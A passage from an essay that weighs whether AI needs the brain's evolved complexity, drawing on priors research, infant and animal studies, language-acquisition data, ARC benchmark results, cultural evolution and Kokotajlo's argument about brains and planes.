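Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, explain how both sides can be partly right. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights that minimise

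squared prediction error + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term is equivalent to a prior belief that every weight is close to zero, and a larger θ means a stronger prior. At θ = 0 the method is ordinary regression. Suppose the learner also knows the direction of each cue, for example that having a football team suggests a city is larger. As θ grows, the weights shrink, but their ratios approach one. Only the ratios matter for choosing between two cities, so in the limit every cue counts equally and the method becomes tallying. A different prior, which suppresses information about correlations between cues, produces take-the-best in the limit if the learner follows only the strongest cue.

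Heuristics and regression are thus two ends of a scale of prior strength. A prior of medium strength gave the most accurate predictions on all 20 datasets, whatever the number of training examples. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely if ever the best policy, and that heuristics do well because they resemble a good prior. They don't consider how much computation each method requires, so people may still have reason to use a heuristic when time is short.

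For the argument from human complexity, this is some evidence that good judgement can need very little machinery. But in all 20 tests, somebody had already chosen the cues. Noticing that football teams are related to a city's size is harder, and neither rule explains how people do it. Gigerenzer and Brighton's example of a fielder catching a high ball has a similar limit. The fielder can ignore wind, spin and distance and just run so that the angle of gaze to the ball stays constant. The rule fits in a sentence, but following it requires a visual system that can track a small moving object while the fielder runs.

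### What infants and mice know without being taught

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, has proposed that infants start with systems of *core knowledge*. Her 2022 book lists six, covering objects, places, number, geometrical forms, agents and social beings. With the object system, for example, infants expect a thing to be a connected whole that moves on a continuous path and doesn't pass through other things.

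Most of the evidence comes from how long infants look. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and back like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing all the way back, through the box, than when it stopped at the box. The researchers inferred that the infants knew the hidden box was still there and solid. Susan Rivera and colleagues later found that infants looked longer at the full swing even with no box behind the screen, perhaps because it contained more movement.

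The evidence for innate social priors has also weakened. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that nearly all the infants they tested reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with 567 infants, 49 per cent chose the helper.

Core knowledge could still exist even if some of the experiments supporting it fail, and the evidence that infants know about objects extends beyond the drawbridge experiment. But infants several months old may have learned what they know rather than been born with it. Researchers can control an animal's experience much more strictly than an infant's.

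Oldfield mice dig a long burrow with a nest and an escape tunnel that stops just short of the surface. Deer mice, a closely related species, dig a short one with no escape tunnel. Oldfield mice whose ancestors lived in cages for many generations still dig the long burrow and escape tunnel when given sand. Hillery Metz and colleagues found that pups raised by parents of the other species kept their own species' digging habits. Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra crossed the two species in 2013 and traced the escape tunnel to a single region of the genome, and the length of the entrance tunnel to at least three others.

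This is good evidence that behaviour can be innate in some detail. But both species dig, and the cross could only identify DNA that differs between them. It couldn't detect any DNA they share for digging, because that DNA did not vary in the experiment, so the results don't show that four stretches of DNA are enough to specify a burrow.

### A video game without the usual clues

In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much adults rely on what they already know. They built a small platform game with ladders, a key and things that kill the player on contact, and gave people almost no instructions. They then redrew the game to hide one kind of clue at a time, without changing its underlying structure.

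| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable things | just over 4 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, so that things look like what they are not | about 6 minutes |
| Surfaces that support the player look like empty space | just under 5 minutes |
| Objects no longer stand out from the background | 7 to 8 minutes |
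| Things that behave alike no longer look alike | 7 to 8 minutes |
| All these clues hidden | over 20 minutes |

The most general expectations saved the most time. Knowing what a key is for helped less than expecting the screen to contain distinct objects, or expecting things that look alike to behave alike. The misleading pictures slowed people more than the plain blocks did. Most versions were about equally hard for a learning program without these expectations, and it needed far more practice than people did on the original.

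Players had spent decades learning about ladders and keys, and probably years playing games, so the experiment can't separate what they inherited from what they learned. It does measure how much prior knowledge helps on this task. People without it still finished, but they took roughly ten times as long.

### Learning to see from a chick's experience

Newborn chicks are good subjects for testing whether a visual system needs built-in knowledge of objects, because an experimenter can control everything they see from hatching. Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was an animated shape on a screen, shown from a narrow range of angles. The chicks could later recognise it from angles they had never seen. That looks like innate knowledge of how an object remains the same object when it turns.

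Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood then gave the same experience to vision transformers, image-processing networks with few built-in assumptions about images. They recreated the chamber in a video-game engine, recorded what a chick moving around it would see, and trained the networks on those recordings alone. The training used one general rule, that images close together in time should get similar internal descriptions. In their 2023 paper, the networks also recognised the objects from new angles, and larger networks needed no more data than smaller ones.

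The comparison favours the machines in one respect, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on the networks' output to tell the objects apart. A chick approaches the right object unprompted, thanks to an innate drive to follow the first moving thing it sees. Still, the visual part of the result seems sound. The apparent knowledge of objects required only a built-in expectation that the world changes gradually, which is much shorter to specify.

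The physical knowledge that infants show in the drawbridge experiment may also be learnable from experience. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one of them physically impossible, and measured which one it predicted worse. The network picked out the impossible clip 98 per cent of the time on one standard test, and even versions trained on about a week of video, less time than a three-month-old has been awake, did better than chance. The network did worse when one object had to affect another, as in a collision, so part of infants' physical knowledge may be harder to learn this way, or may be innate.

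### How much language a child hears

The best-known argument for an innate prior concerns grammar. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few examples to rule out simple rules based on word order, so they must be born expecting rules based on sentence structure. Linguists call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. For example, English speakers turn "The man is happy" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who had learned to move the first "is" would turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted 30 children aged three to five to ask such questions. None of the children made this mistake, though they made many others.

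One reply is that the stimulus is richer than Chomsky thought. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found relevant questions in ordinary text in 2002, although researchers still dispute how many a small child hears. A second reply is that children could get the information from other sentences. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier showed in 2011 that an ideal Bayesian learner would prefer a grammar with nested phrases after analysing speech addressed to one child, even without any questions of the crucial kind. Their learner could represent nested grammars from the start, but it had no built-in preference for them.

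Experiments with neural networks give Chomsky's side some support. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on transcripts of speech to children. The networks learned to predict the next word well, but when they formed questions, they fitted the word-order rule better than the correct one. Networks trained on far more text get such sentences right. A general learner can evidently acquire the structure, but perhaps not from as little data as a child gets.

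A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 270,000 times as many words. The models learn facts, programming and dozens of languages from that text as well as grammar, so grammar alone must take much less. Children can also see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak.

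The BabyLM challenge, held annually since 2023, tests how much of that text is necessary. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the stricter category. In one test, the model has to pick the grammatical sentence from each pair. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was right about 86 per cent of the time after training on 100 million words and 81 per cent after 10 million. Individual people agree with the answer key about 89 per cent of the time. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, though, the version trained on 100 million words scored about 58 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

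So the number of words a child hears seems to be nearly enough for a general learner to acquire most of English grammar, at least as this test measures it, but far too few for common sense. Some early winners also made hundreds of passes through the text, which a child can't do with speech. The organisers limited entrants to ten passes in 2025.

### Moving a prior into a network

Designers trying to speed up learning have often had to choose between a flexible network with weak priors and a Bayesian program with strong priors. The Bayesian program learns from few examples but becomes far too slow for a whole natural language. Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths combined the two approaches in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*.

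They began with a Bayesian prior over simple artificial languages, built from a few operations such as repetition and nesting. One such language contains AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. A program sampled thousands of languages from this prior. For each language, a network trained on a few examples and was then tested, and the training procedure adjusted the network's *starting* weights so that it would learn better in the next round. After many languages, the network could learn a new one quickly from its starting weights.

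This prior-trained network learned new artificial languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian program. It took minutes at most, while the program could take days. An identical network with random starting weights did much worse. McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on more than eight million words of parents' speech to children. It predicted English only slightly better than an ordinary network, and handled nested phrases somewhat better. A prior about nesting evidently helped a lot when examples were few, but little once the network had millions of words to learn from.

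The experiment also fills a gap in the work on genomic bottlenecks, which compressed finished skills rather than the ability to learn. The starting weights are a long list of numbers, but a short program generated all the languages that shaped them. By the inequality for trained systems, the weights can be no more complex than that program, the training code and the random seed combined. A useful ability to learn can therefore have a short description, though finding the weights still took a lot of computation, just as the human ability to learn took a lot of evolution.

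### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet builds the cost of priors and data into his definition of intelligence. We can infer from good chess that a *person* is intelligent, he argues, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used a general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a chess program, whose designers may have done the learning. Somewhat simplified, his formula for intelligence is

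intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

He measures the last three quantities as shares of the shortest program that solves the task. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the training examples account for 400 of those bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Suppose one system starts with 100 relevant bits and another with 700, and each picks up 300 more from experience. If both reach a skill of 1, the first scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and the second 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6.

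Under this definition, built-in complexity lowers a system's score if the system could have managed with less. That is hard to reconcile with the argument from human complexity, which holds that people's intelligence is general because they inherit so much built-in structure. The formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet designed a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

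An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, the rule is to fill any enclosed space with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers shouldn't help. The puzzles use no words or cultural knowledge and assume only priors close to Spelke's core knowledge, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goals. Limiting what a solver needs to know beforehand is meant to make comparisons between people and machines fair.

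ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder puzzles of the same type as ARC-AGI-1 (2019), while ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time, and 100 per cent means matching their performance on every level.

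### The scores, and what they cost

Leading models now score close to the maximum on all three versions. The first three columns below come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, and the last column comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model (late 2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, own memory tools | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
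| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The two columns for ARC-AGI-3 differ in the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and stores what the model keeps between moves. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that these two settings had a large effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that people who compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent in September with an earlier model's 7.8 per cent were therefore comparing results from different harnesses. But scores in the standard harness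 have also risen a lot, from a best of 0.5 per cent in March.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, while its best run with the standard harness scored 62.7 per cent and cost $26,000. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. In an earlier comparison on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gave the cost per task as roughly $5 for a person and $27 for OpenAI's o3-preview.

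GPT-6 Astra needed less experience with the games themselves than people did. With its own memory tools and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, it reduced each game to a compact set of symbols and rules. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines. It doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, since the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals.

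Chollet's formula would still count everything such a model learned in training against it, because its priors come from that training. Much smaller systems give a better idea of what the puzzles require. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random weights on the puzzles alone, including the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model scored 44 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

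Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program whose core knowledge was built in by hand rather than learned. The program has no neural network. It searches for short rules that explain the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for the kinds of pattern that core knowledge covers. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. The built-in priors seem good value at that price, but the program's score is far below those of systems that learned their priors.

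The 2026 competition required entrants to run offline on modest hardware, and Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous year's winner. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 per cent in twelve hours on four graphics cards. It runs several agents at once on one language model with 176 billion parameters. The agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further stage revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. This is weaker evidence for the parts premise than it may seem, because several of those choices only fit a large model onto small machines, and the language model had learned a great deal before anyone added the other parts.

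### Necessary for generality, or a saving in data

Every system here has some prior. The prior in the chick-trained networks is that neighbouring moments are alike, and even a transformer with random weights learns some patterns more easily than others. Such broad priors are necessary, but they take little information to specify.

Specialised priors seem to reduce how much a system has to learn, but machines have acquired much of what Spelke's object system covers, most of English grammar and the concepts behind ARC without having them built in. The reduction can be so large that an animal cannot do without the priors. A mouse that had to learn about hawks by trial and error would probably be killed before it learned to avoid them, and a child does not have three million years to listen to language. The need premise may therefore well be true of people, whose time to learn is limited, while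 the transfer premise fails for a machine that can read far more than any person. The transfer premise is stronger under Chollet's definition, or in work where data is scarce or mistakes have serious consequences.

Particular caution is needed with the language models because people wrote the text they learn from, and human priors affect what people mention and how they divide the world into things. A model trained on that text may get second-hand some of what a child gets from its genes. This objection applies to the high ARC scores, but not to the chick experiment and mostly not to the video experiment. Human text also contains a great deal that no individual's genes or experience could have supplied.

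## What cultural evolution adds to human intelligence

People built up that knowledge through cultural evolution, the selective copying and improvement of knowledge and skills across generations. Nobody has to design the result. Somebody makes a slightly better fish hook, perhaps by accident. Neighbours notice the bigger catch and copy the hook, a later maker corrects a weakness in it, and another combines it with a new kind of line. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, describes a "ratchet effect", in which people tend to keep a useful change once it has spread, so the next change builds on it. Combining techniques speeds this up as their number grows, since ten techniques can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950.

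Intelligent adults can fare badly without the knowledge local people have accumulated. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans into the forests of Darien, in Panama, against the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. The men were experienced frontiersmen, but when their fish hook broke they couldn't replace it. They also failed to make usable spears or canoes, and repeatedly poisoned themselves with unfamiliar plants and animals. Six of them died before a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

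### A recipe that works without an explanation

Processing manioc, or cassava, is Joseph Henrich's well-known example of a technique that one person would be unlikely to invent. Henrich studies human evolution at Harvard, and the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints his account. The starchy root grows well in poor soil, partly because its bitter varieties poison pests. As The Conversation's *Cassava* explains, crushing the plant's cells lets two stored chemicals react and release cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre two more days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

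A cook who only boiled the food to save time could easily think it was safe, because boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. But enough cyanide would remain to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis years later, when she would have little chance of guessing the cause. Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who often trust inherited methods over their own judgement. He also cites experiments in which children and adults watch someone get a reward out of a puzzle box. They tend to copy even the pointless steps, both when they are alone and when the experimenter has told them to leave those steps out.

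Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans copy blindly. They asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether the final wait affects the flavour. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. The hard work comes earlier and has the obvious use of removing the bitterness. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it. Their objection makes manioc poor evidence for blind copying, but either way the cooks remove the last of the cyanide without knowing it is there.

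In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested a similar situation in a laboratory. Students in chains of five took turns moving weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each student saw the previous one's last two arrangements and the speeds they gave. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the later students understood the physics no better than the earlier ones. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that such tasks differ greatly from making a bow or tracking an animal, and that the participants had learned basic physics at school. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that understanding is still useful, because people who know why a technique works can adapt it when their materials or surroundings change.

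### Children compared with apes

If human ability depends so heavily on culture, young children might differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks involved keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. The social tasks involved copying a solution, understanding and producing gestures, or working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

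| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Others' attention and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

To explain these results, Herrmann and colleagues proposed that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire most other distinctively human abilities. They took the results as evidence against the view that humans simply have more general intelligence than apes.

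The averages make the split between social and physical skills look a little too clear, though. The social-learning test had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score, and without it the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks. The overall causality scores were level because of the fourth, a single-trial task in which 74 per cent of the chimpanzees and 23 per cent of the children used a stick to reach a reward. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Humans ran all the tests, which may have helped the children, although the apes were used to human carers and approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did.

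### Population size and the Tasmanian dispute

The number of people who share a skill may affect whether it improves or disappears. In Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), each learner tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Learners typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread β, so a few may do better than the person they copied. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

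change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

A larger group has more chances of producing an exceptional learner. Skill therefore grows only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If the typical loss (α) is five times the spread (β), the group needs about 83 learners. For a skill that is harder to copy, with a loss seven times the spread, the group needs about 616. A group that shrinks below the minimum gradually loses skill, even if its members are as intelligent as their ancestors.

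Henrich used the model to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He argued that the Tasmanians lost bone tools and probably also nets, cold-weather clothing, barbed spears and boomerangs. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) replied that archaeologists have firm evidence for the loss of only one kind of artefact, the bone point. Making one takes a few simple actions, such as breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make.

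Vaesen and colleagues also rejected the assumption that everyone copies the best person, because children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered that the model's result doesn't depend on this assumption. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Skill then changes more slowly, but the minimum population stays the same unless p is zero. This is a good defence of the model, but it doesn't support the Tasmanian example, because Henrich and colleagues left that evidence for a separate paper.

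Comparisons of other societies have given mixed results. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd counted the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies and the working parts of each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored one, and a baited crab trap scored 16. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000, had only 19.

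*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) also found an effect, in 40 farming and herding groups. By Vaesen and colleagues' count, these two studies were the only ones of eight adequate tests that supported the theory. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of losing a food supply predicts tool complexity better than population density does. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies counted only local populations, although people also learned from neighbouring groups. Experiments also conflict. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one in which 366 students designed arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups did better. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues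 had people build paper planes, and the smaller groups improved most.

The effect of contact is clearer among the Inuit of north-west Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people, and the survivors stopped making kayaks, bows and fish spears. They started again about 40 years later, after Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how.

### Whether culture also builds mechanisms of thought

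Culture gives people knowledge, such as recipes and how to build kayaks. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that it also supplies some of the mental mechanisms they learn with, including imitation, language and mindreading (working out what other people believe and want). In her account, genes provide a modest starting point. They make humans more tolerant of one another than other apes are, draw their attention to faces and voices from birth, and give them more powerful versions of the general learning processes found in other animals.

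To imitate a frown, an infant has to connect the sight of a frown with the feeling of making one, although infants can't see their own faces. Heyes thinks they learn the connection by association, because adults constantly copy infants' expressions, so infants see a frown while they feel themselves making one. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes trained people to move one finger whenever they saw a different finger move. Afterward, watching a finger move activated the muscles of the other finger. Experience can evidently change the connection, though an innate connection might be just as changeable.

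Some of the best evidence about mindreading comes from deaf people in Nicaragua, who created a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested adults who had learned an early form of the language that had few signs for mental states. Many failed to predict that someone would look for an object where they wrongly believed it was. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better on the test.

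Nativists, who think the core of mindreading is innate, cite experiments with infants. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for a toy in its real place than when she reached where she should have believed it was. Infants of that age know few words for mental states, if any, so nativists argue that older children fail spoken tests because the tests also require language and self-control. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating several of the infant experiments. Nativists also argue, independently of those results, that beliefs are invisible, so it isn't obvious how a child with no idea of belief could learn from conversation what the word refers to.

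Herrmann and colleagues' results fit both views, because the children they tested had already spent two and a half years among people who talked to them, pointed things out and copied them.

### Reading and counting

Reading is an easier case because genetic evolution has had no time to build a mechanism for it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people never learned it. Yet practised readers have a patch of cortex, usually on the left, that responds strongly to written words. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, including 10 who couldn't read and 22 who had learned only as adults. The better a person read, the more strongly the patch responded to words, even among the late learners. The patch counts as a subsystem that got its function from teaching. Heyes uses literacy as her model for the other gadgets. Literacy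 shows that culture can build a mechanism of thought, but mindreading is much older than writing and develops without school.

Number words are a much smaller invention. A counting system takes only a few lines to write down, but most of arithmetic depends on it. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues reported that Pirahã adults could match a row of spools with the same number of balloons while they could see the spools, but made mistakes once the researchers hid them. Number words therefore seem to help people remember exact quantities, which they can match by eye without the words. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a conventional language. They used money and lived among people who counted, but they couldn't reliably match sets of more than three objects.

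### What a machine can inherit

Human ability depends on culture as well as the brain, so counting the brain's parts understates the complexity behind it. An educated adult relies on reading, counting and thousands of other learned techniques that biological evolution didn't build. Some of this knowledge is spread across many people. For example, no one person knows how to make every part of a smartphone from raw materials. If H, the complexity behind human generality, includes this shared knowledge, it can be much larger than the genome.

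But much of this complexity is written down. The Tukanoan method probably took many generations to find, but a language model can learn it from a one-paragraph description without repeating any of the trials. In the inequality for trained systems, that paragraph counts as data. Culture therefore raises the minimum for a machine that must match an educated adult, but it also undermines the supply premise. A machine can skip the trials only if a human record already exists. Without one, it might need something like the whole history to reach the same abilities.

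*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes large models, like writing, print and libraries before them, as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. It also compares the models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense more information than any person could handle. A price, for instance, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and leaves out most of the detail. A model similarly condenses its training text and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

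Farrell and colleagues don't regard such models as early versions of intelligent agents. People and other animals act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and set new goals. Culture depends on this, because without innovation there would be nothing worth copying. Farrell and colleagues concede that an artificial system might one day do the same, but deny that making large models bigger will produce such a system. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi again call it a category error to treat large models as early forms of self-motivated agents.

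Recent results are hard to reconcile with that denial. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models drew on the mathematical record and added to it when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra discovered unfamiliar rules and goals by acting and observing, which is close to building and revising a model of a world. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so a model can learn methods that nobody wrote down. People did pose the problems and invent the concepts in the proofs, as a defender of Farrell and colleagues could reply, but human mathematicians also inherit most of their problems and concepts. The idea of a cultural technology explains where many of a model's abilities come from, but it doesn't limit what the model can add. Proving a theorem doesn't settle the separate question of whether models choose their own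 goals.

### What text leaves out

Text is only part of the cultural record. Shalizi (2025) notes that culture always passes between minds in some external form, such as speech, a diagram, a demonstration or a bodily practice. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded using written instructions alone. Every successful group had been in contact with people who had a working laser, and even those people couldn't always say which details mattered.

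Reading about a manual skill doesn't replace practice either. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* cites research in which people making stone tools needed practice to predict and control the effects of their movements. In its own experiment, people improved their baskets without a teacher, so a learner can recover some unwritten knowledge by working with the materials.

A language model can learn far more about some activities than others from what people have recorded. Programmers leave code, error messages and corrections, while potters and midwives write down much less of what they know. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages also have little written text. Video can supply some of the missing demonstrations, and a machine can practise in a simulation or with a robot's body, but practice requires resources that copying text does not. These gaps matter most if AGI includes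 physical work, as Dettmers thinks it should, and much less under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which is based mainly on tests of cognitive abilities.

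## Whether evolved complexity is needed or incidental

The transfer premise says that a machine needs as much complexity as a person. Whether this is right depends on why the brain is complicated. If intelligence itself requires the complexity, a machine will need it too. But if the complexity comes from the way evolution works, or from animals being short of food and time, an engineer could leave much of it out.

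### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that the complexity, mystery and efficiency of the brain are almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build. He writes about "transformative" AI, which needs to have very large effects on the world but need not match people at everything. The reasoning works equally well for AGI:

1. Suppose that a simple neural network would be enough, provided it was ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long.
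2. Evolution could hardly have used that design. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would give predators and accidents far more chances.
3. Evolution could search for clever modules and instincts at no extra cost, since millions of animals were living and dying in every generation anyway.
4. Human brains would therefore be just as complicated, efficient and hard to understand as they are now, even though a simple design would work.
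5. Finding that brains have these features tells us almost nothing about whether a simple design would work.

The energy needed in the second step is easy to estimate. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, so a brain that used ten times as much would nearly triple the body's total.

Kokotajlo adds that much of the brain's complexity may have little to do with ability. A brilliant animal with no interest in food or mates leaves no offspring, so evolution had to shape what animals want as well as what they can do. He suggests that most of the instincts, built-in priors and even modules may exist to shape what animals want. This fits Byrnes's account of the steering subsystem, since an AGI could do without most of that subsystem's drives.

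We can express the argument as a likelihood ratio, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds that no simple design works:

likelihood ratio = P(complicated brain, if no simple design works) ÷ P(complicated brain, if a simple design works)

Kokotajlo claims that the ratio is very close to one. For example, someone might be 80 per cent confident that no simple design works, which is odds of 4 to 1. They might think evolution was 99 per cent likely to produce a complicated brain if they are right, and 97 per cent likely if a simple but wasteful design exists. The ratio is then 1.02, so learning that the brain is complicated raises their confidence from 80 to 80.3 per cent.

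The result changes if the simple design would also work at the brain's present size and with one childhood's experience. Natural selection would probably have favoured such a design, so if one existed, the chance of a complicated brain might be only 50 per cent. The ratio is then 1.98, and confidence that there is no such design rises from 80 to 89 per cent. The brain is thus some evidence against a simple design that works within those limits, but hardly any against one that needs far more hardware and data, and developers can supply a good deal of both.

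Sceptics often list many features that brains have and machines lack. These features are not independent evidence that the complexity is needed, because a general tendency of evolution to complicate things would explain all of them. Ten independent features, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, would multiply the odds that it is needed by 1.63. But someone who already knows that the brain evolved learns little from the tenth example that they didn't learn from the first.

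None of this shows that a simple design exists. The person in the example is still 80 per cent confident that none does, and may have good reasons. But if that confidence came from looking at the brain, they have counted the same evidence twice.

Kokotajlo also says that a sound argument from the brain would have to show that AI needs some particular property, and that developers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. He sketches one about learning from few examples. An AI that manages a company can't make millions of expensive mistakes while it learns, and decades of research had not produced machines that learn as quickly as people. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it, partly because he suspected some of its claims were false. Within a year, a program called EfficientZero had matched typical human scores on Atari games after two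 hours of play on each. Playing Atari is a narrow skill, but the result shows how quickly a claim about what developers won't soon achieve can fail.

### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo's main analogy is powered flight. In the 1890s a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, including how they soared for long distances without flapping and how they kept their balance in gusts. Engineers built aeroplanes anyway, using fixed wings and propellers.

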